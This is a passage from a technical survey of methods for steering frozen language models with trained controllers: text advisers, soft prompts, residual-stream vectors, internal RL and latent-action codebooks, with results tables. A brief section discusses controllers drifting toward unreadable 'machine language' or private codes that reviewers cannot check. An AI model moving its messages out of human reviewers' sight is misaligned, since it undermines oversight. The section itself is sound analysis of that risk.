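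$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log \pi(y_t \mid h, a, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid h, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far and $\pi$ is the adviser's own model, which stands in for the base model's hidden probabilities. AdviSD keeps a correction only if $c$ is far enough from zero. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the values that unrelated advice from other tasks produces. When the adviser stays silent, $c$ is always zero, so flagged silences skip this filter. A copy of the adviser then reads the feedback, and the adviser learns to match that copy's token probabilities.

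On BFCL-v3, a test of tool use over several turns, the results were as follows.

| Base model | Alone | Untrained adviser | Adviser trained on rewards only | AdviSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57.8% | 56.1% | 61.4% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.9% | 54.2% | 58.9% | 63.1% |

Much of the improvement comes from the filter. Across this test and a second one, keeping the same number of corrections at random instead lowered scores by 2.5 to 4.9 points.

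In one training run with Claude, the adviser stayed silent in 23.8% of its decisions during the first 20 updates and 43.5% during the second half of training. Silence became more common as the adviser improved, but Agrawal and colleagues never removed the option to abstain, so their results don't show how much it contributed. In one variant, they stopped training on flagged silences, which lowered scores by 0.6 to 1.7 points.

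In a worked example from Agrawal and colleagues, a user asks for a flight within a $1,500 budget and says that any travel class will do. Without advice, Gemini asks which class the user prefers and never books. The adviser tells it to book and suggests economy, and the booking succeeds. Over the conversation, the adviser makes six recommendations and stays silent seven times. The example comes from 16 long tasks chosen because the advised system had solved them before. In a fresh run of all 16, both systems passed 13, the advised system alone passed two and the unadvised system alone passed one. Even in this favourable sample, the advised system seldom succeeded where the unadvised one failed.

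Asawa and colleagues let the base model call the adviser whenever it was stuck, but frontier models rarely did. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) instead uses training examples to teach the adviser when not to intervene. It runs the base model under several strategies on each training input and records which one scored best. On a shopping task and a long-form writing task, it treats a tie as a reason to change nothing. The adviser then learns from these labels by supervised training, without reinforcement learning.

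### One shared prompt or new advice for each input

Let $V(x,z)$ be the base model's expected reward on question $x$ with message $z$. The best shared prompt can never beat the best message for each question:

$$\max_z \mathbb{E}_x\left[V(x,z)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_z V(x,z)\right]$$

If $z$ may be empty, the right-hand side is also at least as high as the unaided model's score. But a real adviser has to guess the best message from the question. Koyluoglu measured how much this reduces the gain on BIRD, a test of writing database queries, with a 4B Qwen base model. Choosing the best of nine strategies for each question after seeing the scores would have added 20.1 points. Rerunning those choices added only 11.3 points, so a large part of the first figure was luck. The trained adviser, which saw the question and an accompanying hint, added 3.1 points.

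Separate advice for each input is most useful when inputs need different things. Asawa and colleagues assigned each of 100 users a preferred review length and scored GPT-4o mini on how closely its reviews matched it, with 1 for an exact match. The model scored 0.62 alone, 0.63 with a prompt listing all 100 preferences, and 0.85 with an adviser that had learned the preferences from scores. A program that looked up the current user's preference and added only that to the prompt would be a stronger baseline, but someone would have to know the preferences first.

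Advisers may also transfer to new tasks better than shared prompts do. Agrawal and colleagues optimised shared prompts with GEPA on BFCL-v3, then tested them on four other benchmarks. The prompts lowered every measured score. AdviSD advisers trained on BFCL-v3 raised the average score by 2.7 points with Gemini and 3.6 with Claude.

A shared prompt is cheaper to run because it adds only a longer input and perhaps a longer answer. Koyluoglu's 8B adviser for a financial research agent raised the cost per query from $0.93 to $1.14 and the waiting time from 214 to 257 seconds. The share of grading criteria the agent satisfied rose from 52.9% to 56.6%. Advice was also cheaper than the agent's own high-effort setting, which reached 56.0% at $1.81 per query.

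Shared prompts and per-question advice differ far more in how much text there is to review. One person can read a shared prompt before anyone uses it. An adviser that writes 70 words for each of 10,000 daily questions produces 700,000 words a day, and reviewers could read only a sample. Koyluoglu's financial adviser avoids much of this problem by filling in a form. It picks from four strategies, 103 standard instructions and a few settings such as sources and length, so a reviewer can read the possible instructions in advance, if not every combination. Leaving out the standard instructions removed the whole gain in a validation test.

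General instructions are not always enough, however. On the shopping task, telling the base model to click every required option didn't help, but naming the exact button for the size did. Giving the model only the sizes and colours, which a simple text-matching program could have found, raised the success rate from 3.8% to 19.4%. Adding the adviser's other fields raised it to 23.2%.

### Moving text between models

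A prompt written for one language model can be given to any other, whereas a steering vector cannot be added to a model of a different width. The prompt may not help the new model, however. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested optimised prompts across 11 models on a language-inference task, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average when a prompt was moved to a different model. Results were better in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), where 31 of 49 transfers helped, 16 hurt and two made no difference. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimised for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 too, though generally by less. In *APO-DD* (2026), several prompts that had improved Qwen3.5-9B's performance made Gemma-4-12B perform worse than it did with the starting prompt.

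A developer can also reuse the controller with a new model and have it write new text for that model. Singhal and colleagues did this on Enigmata, giving their trained controller new traces from each model. Its prompts raised the score of gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the training model, by 12.3 points on average. They raised gpt-5-nano's score by only 1.2 points and lowered the scores of three other models by 1.7 to 3.4 points.

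Asawa and colleagues' advisers transferred between model families more successfully. An adviser trained with GPT-4o mini raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score for matching review lengths from 0.433 to 0.836, and another raised Claude 4.5 Haiku's Kalamang score from 40.2 to 45.1. When Agrawal and colleagues swapped their advisers between Gemini and Claude, the AdviSD advisers beat those trained on rewards alone by 3.1 points in each direction, but did not match advisers trained for the receiving model.

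These differences probably depend on what the text contains. Information such as a user's preferred response length or the meaning of a Kalamang phrase is useful to any model that lacks it. A warning about one model's common mistakes may be useless to a model that makes different ones, or may make it worse at something it already does well. Text is the easiest kind of control to move between models, but a developer still has to test it on the new model.

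### Readable messages from an opaque writer

One objection is that reviewers still can't see what the adviser has learned. The adviser is itself a language model with billions of parameters, and its weights are no easier to interpret than the base model's. A reviewer who reads its advice on one question can't tell why it gave that advice or what it would write for an unusual question.

A controller that writes prompts or advice can affect the base model only through its messages, so a log of those messages records every intervention in full. A tester can also delete or edit a message and rerun the base model to see what changes. The case is stronger for a shared prompt, because the operator can discard the controller once the prompt is written, and then nothing else it learned can affect an answer.

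Reading the advice can also reveal when an adviser has started doing the base model's task. In one of Asawa and colleagues' examples, a user named Matei wants ten-word reviews. Before training, the adviser invented a preference for 500 to 600 words. After training, it asked for 8 to 10 words and supplied a finished eleven-word review of *Frankenstein* for the base model to copy.

The reward does not require the messages to stay this clear, since a plain sentence and a private code earn the same score if they lead to the same answer. Effective prompts can be unreadable, and Li and colleagues suggested that future controllers might use a "machine language" that is less intuitive to people but better at guiding the model. They penalized their controller for drifting from its original language, which discourages unreadable messages. Singhal and colleagues used no such penalty, yet the prompt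 they reproduce is still ordinary English. Successful transfer is also evidence against a private code, because one that only GPT-4o mini understood would be unlikely to nearly double Claude's score.

Even clear advice can be hard to judge. The untrained adviser in the tax experiment wrote comments in ordinary English, yet they lowered accuracy. A reviewer who doesn't know Kalamang can read advice on translating a sentence but may not be able to tell whether it is right.

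## The case for soft prompts

A controller that writes text has to choose among existing words, so it can't change a word slightly to see whether the answer improves. A soft prompt takes the same place in the input as an ordinary prompt but can contain any vectors. A developer can then calculate how a small change to each number in those vectors would affect the probability of a correct answer, and adjust all of them at once. Ordinary words also enter the model as vectors, so every ordinary prompt is a possible soft prompt. The best soft prompt of a given length must therefore be at least as good as the best ordinary prompt of that length, though training may not find it.

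### Vectors at the input or at every layer

The simplest version is *prompt tuning*. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, placed learned vectors in front of the text and trained them on labelled examples, leaving Google's T5 model unchanged. For the largest T5, with 11 billion weights, five vectors contain 20,480 numbers. Across eight language-understanding tasks, prompt tuning performed worse than full weight training for small models but matched it for the largest, where even a single vector worked well. In Llama 3.1 8B, a 20-vector soft prompt is about 0.001% of the model's size.

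*Prefix tuning* intervenes at every layer. In attention, each position supplies a key and a value, and later positions use the keys to weight the values. A soft prompt at the input sets only the starting vectors, from which the model computes keys and values layer by layer. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, learned the keys and values themselves. For GPT-2 Medium, this took 250,000 to 500,000 numbers, about 0.1% of the model's size. In Llama 3.1 8B, where each key and each value has 1,024 numbers, a 20-position prefix would contain 1.3 million numbers, 16 times as many as the soft prompt.

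Training vectors at every layer, rather than only at the input, made a large difference in Li and Liang's 2021 experiments. They had GPT-2 Medium turn tables of restaurant data into sentences and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts. A full prefix, with vectors at every layer, scored 69.7, slightly above the 68.2 from training all the weights. Vectors at the input alone reached 62.2 at best. Placing the full set of vectors between the table and the sentence gave 67.9, which the researchers attributed to the vectors not influencing how the model read the table. Lester and colleagues' success with input-only vectors on the 11-billion-weight T5 suggests that larger models need the extra layers less, although the tasks were also different. Recent work still uses the input-only form. For example, *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through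 Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) trains 32 vectors to bring a frozen model's grading closer to that of human annotators.

### New vectors for each input

All of these prompts are static. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *IDPG*, replaced the fixed vectors with a small network that produces new ones for each input:

$$P(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h(x) + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $h(x)$ is the frozen model's summary of the input, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $P(x)$ is the soft prompt. If $W_2$ is zero, every input gets the same prompt $b_2$, which is ordinary prompt tuning. In reinforcement learning terms, $h(x)$ is the state and the whole set of vectors is one action. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giant Frozen Language Models* (2022) used a similar design, with a separate small language model to read the input.

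Wu and colleagues trained their network on labelled examples, without a reward. They tested it with RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million weights, and averaged the scores over ten language-understanding tasks.

| Where the vectors go | Same vectors for every input | New vectors for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | 88.8 | 89.0 |
| Every layer | 90.3 | 91.9 |

The every-layer version in the last column trains only 134,000 parameters and beats ordinary prompt tuning by 3.1 points. Half of that gain comes from using every layer. Choosing vectors for each input added 1.6 points when they were used at every layer, but only 0.2 when they were used just at the input layer. It also requires the model to process each input twice.

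### INTACT

*INTACT* (Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues, 2026) trained a controller of this kind partly by reward, and one of its four base models was Llama 3.1 8B. The controller, an encoder with 107 million parameters, reads the base model's final-layer vectors for the question and produces a block of four new vectors, which go after the question. The base model processes the longer input, and the encoder reads the result and produces the next block. After four blocks, a 60-token question has grown to 76 positions. The base model then writes its reasoning and answer as ordinary text, without further intervention.

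The first training stage teaches the blocks to stand in for written reasoning. The training problems come with solutions in short arithmetic steps $z_1, z_2, \ldots$, and the first $i$ blocks $v_{1:i}$ have to affect the rest of the solution, $u$, as the first $i$ written steps would:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \frac{1}{|u|}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, z_{1:i}, u_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, v_{1:i}, u_{<t})\big)$$

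A second penalty applies when all four blocks are in place. The steered model writes an answer freely, and the penalty measures how much its token probabilities differ from those of the unsteered model. Without this penalty, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the GSM8K word problems was 42.9%, compared with 77.6% unsteered.

The second stage optimizes correctness. For each question, the steered model writes eight answers, and a program gives each a reward of 1 or 0. As in GRPO, comparing the rewards within the group gives each answer $y_g$ an advantage $\hat{A}_g$. Training then raises

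$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{g=1}^{8} \frac{\hat{A}_g}{|y_g|} \sum_t \log p\big(y_{g,t} \mid x, v_\theta(x), y_{g,<t}\big)$$

by changing only the encoder's parameters $\theta$. All eight answers follow the same 16 vectors, $v_\theta(x)$. The variety comes from the base model's choice of words, and the encoder learns by backpropagation through the frozen layers, as the steering vectors of Sinii and colleagues did. This stage uses 76,800 scored answers, plus about 12,000 to find questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.

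The table gives accuracy on GSM8K. For the unsteered Llama models, it shows the score from the better of two prompt formats. The last two columns are for models whose weights Tire and colleagues or earlier researchers trained on worked solutions.

| Base model | Unsteered | INTACT, stage 1 | INTACT, stage 2 | Weights trained on short arithmetic steps | Weights trained on full written solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
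| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.3% | 44.2% | 48.7% | 61.6% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.8% | 77.9% | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.4% | 83.7% | 83.6% | 74.2% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 77.6% | 78.0% | 79.7% | 74.8% | 81.8% |

The prompt format matters most for Llama 3.1 8B. Given only the question, it scored 72.3% and nearly always kept writing until it hit the 768-token limit. Its standard chat format mostly fixed this, so a fair estimate of INTACT's gain is about 5 points, less than half of the 11.3 points measured against the question-only prompt. INTACT also beats training the weights on the short arithmetic steps for the three larger models, but loses to training them on full written solutions for all four.

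For Llama 3.1 8B, the reward stage left accuracy unchanged but cut the average answer from 269 tokens to 182. The unsteered model in its chat format averaged 186. The reward contains no term for length, but dividing by $|y_g|$ gives each token in a short correct answer more weight than each token in a long one, which may explain the change.

Tire and colleagues also checked whether the vectors need to depend on the question. With Llama 3.1 8B, giving each question the vectors meant for another lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 70.9% in a single stage 1 run. That shows the encoder's vectors are specific to the question, but a good static prompt might still do as well. To test this, they compared an encoder trained on mathematics, science and code with 16 fixed vectors trained in the same way, using Llama 3.2 3B.

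| Benchmarks | Unsteered | Same 16 vectors for every question | New vectors for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4) | 68.8% | 70.9% | 71.1% |
| Science (5) | 57.4% | 64.6% | 73.6% |
| Commonsense (3) | 42.6% | 48.5% | 61.6% |

The static prompt was almost as good as the encoder on mathematics, so a developer in the running example would have little reason to train an encoder. The encoder was clearly better on the other subjects. Better formatting is unlikely to explain that gap, since fixed vectors can also teach a model to format its answers.

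### Prompts as evidence

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe prompting as Bayesian conditioning. On this view, pretraining gives a model prior beliefs about which tasks it may face, and a prompt is evidence about the current one. They tested the idea on small networks trained to predict coin flips, where each sequence came from a coin with a randomly chosen bias. After seeing $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of

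$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

Suppose the task is now to predict flips of one particular coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt of six flips containing one head brings the prediction to 2/8, or 25%. If the next flip is heads, the prediction jumps to 33%, although the coin hasn't changed. Ordinary six-flip prompts supply too little evidence to keep the prediction at 20%, and none of the 64 possible ones gave optimal predictions. Six learned vectors made the network predict as well as if it knew the coin's bias, and performance declined only slightly on sequences four times as long as those used to train the vectors.

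Soft prompts fell short on a mixture of two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, with an equal chance of facing either. The ideal predictor starts with a 50% chance of heads and moves quickly toward 20% or 80% as flips arrive. To do this, it must treat 20% and 80% as the only possible biases. After their pretraining, these networks respond to any set of flips by favoring a single range of biases, so no ordinary prompt can limit them to those two values. This argument doesn't rule out soft prompts, because they don't correspond to actual flips. Soft prompts improved the predictions but never made them optimal, even with 25 vectors. Training all the weights achieved optimal predictions, as did LoRA, a less resource-intensive method that adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights.

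These were tiny networks with fixed prompts trained on example sequences, so the result doesn't show that a controller would fail in the same way. A controller that could replace its vectors after a few flips might identify the coin and switch to the right prompt. A task that requires a skill the model lacks is probably a more serious obstacle. Genewein and colleagues cite Petrov, Torr and Bibi, who found in theoretical work that prefixes can bring out a model's existing skills but can't teach it new ones.

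### Access and transfer

INTACT needs gradients to pass through the base model, but *Dialogue Action Tokens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that reward training does not require them. Its controller steers Llama 2 7B in simulated negotiations and other social scenarios. Before each reply, the controller reads the model's final vector for the conversation and outputs 64 numbers, which a fixed matrix expands into two input vectors. Trial and error is practical because the controller chooses 64 numbers rather than the 8,192 in the two vectors.

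The researchers recorded 10,000 three-round conversations while adding random noise to the 64 numbers. They trained a critic to predict the score from the state and the action, then adjusted the controller to raise the predicted score. This stage needs no gradients through the base model, but it does need to read the model's final vector and insert new vectors at the input, so it won't work through a text-only service. An earlier stage, which trained the matrix by having the controller imitate the unsteered model, did require gradients through the base model. Steering raised the average score from 3.24 to 3.59, compared with 3.53 for GPT-4. The margins of error were about 0.14 at 68% confidence, so the lead over GPT-4 could easily be chance.

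There is little evidence that soft prompts transfer between models, and Genewein and colleagues list transfer as an open question. Even a vector of the right width may mean something different to another model. Tire and colleagues train a separate encoder for each base model, which takes just under 17 hours on one GPU for Llama 3.2 3B. The vectors are also hard to interpret. Lester and colleagues looked up the words nearest to their vectors, but translating vectors this way can be misleading.

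### How much of this work uses rewards

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 train a soft-prompt policy by reward, and INTACT is the clearest example. Several others come close:

- Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, trained soft prefixes with GRPO on a frozen model, but assigned them to questions without regard to content, so the setting is static. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, one reward-trained prefix averaged 40.3% on MATH-500, compared with 28.5% for supervised prefix tuning and 47.6% for GRPO on all the weights.
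- *MemGen* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to decide *when* to insert memory vectors into a frozen model. The network that generates the vectors stays fixed during that training.
- *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) fits a static soft prompt to correct answers from a model that had already undergone reinforcement learning, so the reward has only an indirect effect.
- *Memorilla* (2026) generates memory vectors for a frozen model but learns from target answers instead of rewards.

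One reason for the shortage may be that learned vectors lack the action probabilities that GRPO needs. *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) studies models that reason in vectors instead of words. Like INTACT, it avoids the problem by training the vectors only through the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Exploring with the vectors themselves is riskier because, according to *Latent-GRPO* (2026), unrestricted exploration can push a model into states unlike any in its training, where it may never stop generating.

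## The case for adding directions to the residual stream

Prompts and soft prompts both change the base model's input. The argument for directions is that the model may already represent goals and strategies by the middle of the network, and a controller can act on those representations without finding an input that produces them. The controller adds a vector to the residual stream between two layers, and the remaining layers compute the details. In the mathematics task, one vector might lead the model to look for a pattern in the odd numbers and another to add them up one at a time.

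Fixed vectors trained by reward work well in language models, but the most striking results for a controller that chooses its interventions come from small networks that move an agent around a simulated world.

### One fixed vector per layer

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) added one learned vector at the end of every layer and left the original weights unchanged. During training, an answer earned a reward of 1 if it contained the correct result in a box and 0 otherwise. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method trains 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 numbers in total. That is about 0.0016% of the model's eight billion weights, which matches the figure in the final version of the paper.

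Four models were trained on either GSM8K or MATH, and the vectors were compared with reinforcement learning on all the weights. The table shows accuracy when the training and test questions came from the same dataset.

| Model | GSM8K: untrained | GSM8K: vectors | GSM8K: all weights | MATH: untrained | MATH: vectors | MATH: all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 32.5% | 50.8% | 52.4% |
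| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% | 0.8% | 22.1% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 86.5% | 28.7% | 65.3% | 70.4% |

The vectors achieved at least 80% of the gain from full training in every case. They came closest to matching full training on the Instruct model in the running example. The other three models scored 5 to 7 points lower with vectors than with full training on GSM8K, and two of them scored about 5 points lower on MATH. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored higher on MATH with vectors, which the researchers attribute to the regularizing effect of training so few parameters.

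Some of these gains probably come from formatting. A model that scores 1% on school word problems most likely isn't putting its answers in a box. Even the Instruct model's starting score of 66.0% is low, since Zhou and colleagues measured 82.9% for it without steering. Formatting affects the comparison with full training less, because both methods started from the same score.

*Think small*, a poster by Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues for the final version of the paper, reports later experiments on harder problems. It gives average scores on six mathematics tests for seven models with up to 14 billion weights. For six of the models, vectors and full training scored within about one point of each other. The exception was again Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training, which scored 9.1% with vectors and 11.5% with full training.

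Sinii and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens reasoning skills from pretraining. Their argument relies on the assumption that a vector can only amplify what a network already contains. This is plausible because 131,072 numbers leave little room for new knowledge, but the experiments don't test it directly.

For the three models that fell short on GSM8K, training LoRA adapters instead reduced the gap to between 1.1 and 2.4 points. A LoRA adapter's contribution, unlike a fixed vector's, depends on the current activations. LoRA also has more trained parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from responding to the activations.

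Their follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tested whether adding a vector at one layer is enough. When the model sampled its tokens at random, a single vector helped at most of the layers tested, but none matched a full set of vectors. Several did match the full set when the model always took the most likely token. Sinii and colleagues suggest that training a single vector finds the right mechanism but leaves the model's token choices too random.

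Full sets of vectors transferred unevenly between closely related models. Vectors trained on Llama 3.1 8B gave the Instruct version 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors, but the Instruct version's vectors gave Llama 3.1 8B only 28% of its own gain. In the Qwen2.5 7B family, vectors from the mathematics model made the Instruct model worse.

### Goals inside a network that predicts actions

A fixed vector cannot steer a model toward one goal and then switch to another. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained a controller that can, using a method they call *internal reinforcement learning* (internal RL). Their base models were small networks rather than language models. Each had a residual stream 256 numbers wide and predicted the next action of an agent in a simulated world.

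In one of these worlds, a six-layer transformer moves an agent up, down, left or right on a grid of 49 squares. Four squares are walls and eight have different colours, and the agent must visit coloured squares in a set order. In the other, a recurrent network controls a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", by setting the torque at its eight joints. The ant must visit four coloured areas in order.

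The base models learned by imitating expert agents on simpler tasks. Their training records contained observations and actions, but no rewards or goal labels. In the grid world, the experts always visited the colours in fixed pairs (0 then 1, 2 then 3, and so on), with three pairs in each task. The test task has six pairs:

$$0\text{-}1,\;\; 2\text{-}3,\;\; 4\text{-}5,\;\; 6\text{-}7,\;\; 0\text{-}1,\;\; 2\text{-}3$$

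None of the five transitions between these pairs appears in the training tasks. The ant's test task also consists entirely of new transitions. Visiting a wrong colour ends the attempt, and the only reward is a 1 for completing the whole sequence.

To check whether the base model represented the experts' goals, the researchers trained linear classifiers to identify the current pair from the residual stream. In the grid world, accuracy jumped from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network. Guessing among the four pairs would give about 25%. No classifier could be right every time, because the first steps towards red may also lead to green.

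They then tried to set the goal themselves. For each one, they trained a matrix $U$ that changes the stream $e$ at one layer:

$$e \leftarrow e + Ue$$

Unlike a fixed vector, $Ue$ depends on what the network is currently representing. Switching on the right matrices in the right order solved the test tasks with a high success rate, without retraining the base model. The intervention worked best near the middle of the network. Later layers still contain information about the goal, but fewer layers remain after them to turn it into movements.

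### The metacontroller

That experiment needed goal labels to choose the matrix at each step. Kobayashi and colleagues next trained a second network, the *metacontroller*, to create its own matrices and decide when to change them. The base model stayed frozen, and the training records were again unlabelled. At each time step $t$, the metacontroller does four things:

1. An encoder proposes a code of eight numbers, $\tilde{z}_t$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\Sigma_t$.
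2. A switching gate $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, mixes the proposal with the previous code.
3. A decoder turns the resulting code $z_t$ into a matrix $U_t$.
4. The metacontroller adds $U_t e_t$ to the stream at the middle of the base model, which then predicts the next action.

The gate uses the rule

$$z_t = \beta_t\,\tilde{z}_t + (1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1}$$

The new code replaces the old one when $\beta_t = 1$. The old code stays in use while $\beta_t = 0$, so a single code can guide dozens of movements.

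Training is self-supervised, which means that the targets come from the records themselves. The metacontroller minimizes

$$\sum_t \Big[-\ln p(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, z_{1:t}) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_t,\Sigma_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big]$$

where $a_t$ is the expert's action, $o_{1:t}$ is everything observed so far, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term favours codes that help the base model predict what the expert did. The encoder sees the whole record, including the future, because an expert's goal often becomes clear only when the expert gets there.

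Because the encoder has access to the future, it could pass each next action through the code. The KL penalty discourages this by penalising any departure from a standard normal distribution. The encoder incurs a smaller penalty if it sends the goal once, closes the gate and proposes uninformative codes until the goal changes. The penalty also ensures that codes drawn at random from a standard normal distribution produce sensible behaviour, which is necessary when the controller starts learning from reward.

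The trained gate was almost always close to 0 or 1, and it switched when the expert's goal changed. The objective didn't directly require either result. Unlike the encoder, the gate uses only the past, so it can operate when the future is unknown.

The codes also carried over to new situations. The researchers collected codes that had been active when the ant reached a particular colour, then switched to one of them partway through a different run. The ant reached the intended colour in 36% of attempts, compared with 23% without the intervention. For a transition that never occurred in the training data, the success rate rose from 10% to 24%. The researchers drew the codes at random, so the results show that a code has a stable meaning, but not how reliable the best code would be.

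### Learning from reward over a short code

For reinforcement learning, a new policy replaces the encoder. Its only input is the residual stream up to the current step, and it is the only part still being trained. The policy chooses a code, and the decoder turns that code into a matrix. The base model then acts with that matrix applied until the gate signals a switch and the policy chooses a new code.

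This greatly reduces how many numbers the policy has to choose. An ant run can last 500 steps with eight torques each, or 4,000 numbers. If the gate switches once per goal, the policy chooses four codes of eight numbers each, or 32 in total.

Kobayashi and colleagues avoid having the policy output raw vectors to add to the residual stream. Without gradients through the base model, the policy would have to find 256 good numbers at every step by trial and error. They call this an exceedingly difficult setting for reinforcement learning. The search would be larger in Llama 3.1 8B, where producing a new vector at each token of a 500-token answer would mean choosing about two million numbers. Sinii and colleagues avoid this search by training fixed vectors with backpropagation.

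Backpropagating through the base model is also possible when the controller outputs a code, but the resulting estimates can be noisy. Suppose the policy makes one choice at the start, $z = \mu + \epsilon$, where $\mu$ is its preferred code and $\epsilon$ is random noise with variance 1. After $T$ actions, it receives a reward $r$. Backpropagation estimates how to change $\mu$ as

$$r\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_z \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z)$$

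where $s_t$ is the history and $\pi$ gives the steered base model's action probabilities. Internal RL estimates it as

$$r\,\epsilon$$

If a random change to the code came before a success, the policy moves in the direction of that change. Both estimates are correct on average, but the sum picks up noise from every action, so its variance grows with the length of the run and the number of values in each action. The variance of $r\epsilon$ doesn't depend on either, though it grows with the size of the code. Internal RL therefore has the advantage when a short code controls a long run of actions, but would lose it if the code were thousands of numbers long.

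### What the experiments found

When the pretrained base model chose individual actions, it completed the test tasks about once in a million attempts. A rate this low can result from several moderately unlikely steps in a row. In the grid world, if each of the five new transitions had an independent 6% chance of success, all five would succeed about once in 1.3 million attempts.

Reinforcement learning on the base model's weights, using a method similar to GRPO, failed because it almost never received a reward. Internal RL reached a high success rate in both worlds, though the ant's scores are relative to the expert, which completed the test task only 70% of the time. No alternative succeeded within a million attempts, including CompILE, an earlier method for discovering reusable sequences of actions. These results are medians over 30 runs, with the best learning rate chosen separately for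 each method.

Two of the failed alternatives were ablations of internal RL, each with one part changed. One forced the gate open at every step, so the policy had to choose a new code for each action. This version succeeded fairly often at the start of training but didn't improve. Random codes evidently led to some rewards, but the policy made so many choices in each run that it couldn't learn which ones had mattered.

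The other ablation trained the base model and the metacontroller together, and success stayed close to zero. For most penalty strengths, the combined system switched codes only once, at the very beginning. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the base model must be frozen for the metacontroller to discover useful goals. The ant experiment supports this directly, because the base model started from its pretrained weights and the only change was that training could update them. The grid-world version also removed the separate pretraining, since both networks started from random weights.

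The tasks suit the method unusually well because each is a sequence of familiar goals in an unfamiliar order, which is the structure the metacontroller is designed to detect. Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution about their results because the setting was so controlled.

### From simulated worlds to language models

No one appears to have published a test of internal RL on a language model. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest reasoning in language models as a promising next step. A controller that picked a strategy every few sentences would have far fewer choices to learn than one that acted on every token. But two features of their experiments may not carry over to language models.

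Internal RL would have a large advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning only on problems that the base model almost never solves but could solve by combining steps it already knows. In the mathematics task, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct already solves many of the questions, so ordinary reinforcement learning gets plenty of reward to learn from.

The quality of the demonstrations also matters. The base models learned useful goals even from experts that made random moves, but the metacontroller found those goals less reliably as the demonstrations became noisier, so the researchers gave it cleaner demonstrations. Written solutions contain detours and corrections, and often have no clear point where one strategy ends and another begins.

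Two language-model controllers share parts of the design. Dialogue Action Tokens, the soft-prompt method for negotiations, also combines imitation with reward learning over a short code, but it acts at the input instead of the middle of the network. Cho and colleagues' feature controller acts on the residual stream, but it has no gate to hold a choice and no memory of earlier tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues gave their policy a memory because one layer's current activations may not contain everything relevant about the past.

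### A codebook of latent actions

Another way to shrink the action space is to learn a fixed list of codes, called a codebook, and have the controller choose one for each token. *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (Li, Lang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 128 codes for two Qwen2.5-VL models, which converse about images. The paper calls the codes *latent actions* because the training data contain no labels for them. Its method extends CoLA, which introduced latent actions for text-only models.

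The codes get their meaning in two stages. First, a network takes both the text so far and the next token as input and selects one of the 128 codes. The language model must reproduce that token from the earlier text and the code alone, so each code comes to carry information about what follows. A separate policy then learns to predict the same codes without seeing the next token. In reinforcement learning, this policy chooses the codes and the language model turns each one into a token.

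A code enters after the last transformer layer, where a small network merges it with the model's final vector. This makes the method closer to choosing output tokens than to steering a plan in the middle of the network. Once the policy has chosen a code, the model always takes the most likely token, so the policy can reach at most 128 tokens at any point. Each choice carries 7 bits, compared with about 17 when choosing from the full vocabulary of 152,000. The policy still makes the same number of choices, whereas internal RL reduces that number too.

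The base model stays fixed only during reinforcement learning. Before that stage, Li and colleagues fine-tuned its transformer layers and output head on half of the training examples for each task. They did the same for the ordinary token-level methods, so the comparison is fair in this respect. But the codebook controls a model already fine-tuned for the task, and the results don't show how well it would steer a model without that fine-tuning.

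They tested the method on role-playing and personalized conversation, using GRPO and three related algorithms. A language model compared each reply with a reference answer, and a score of 1 means the two were equally good.

| Algorithm | 3B model: tokens | 3B model: latent actions | 7B model: tokens | 7B model: latent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.831 | 0.893 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
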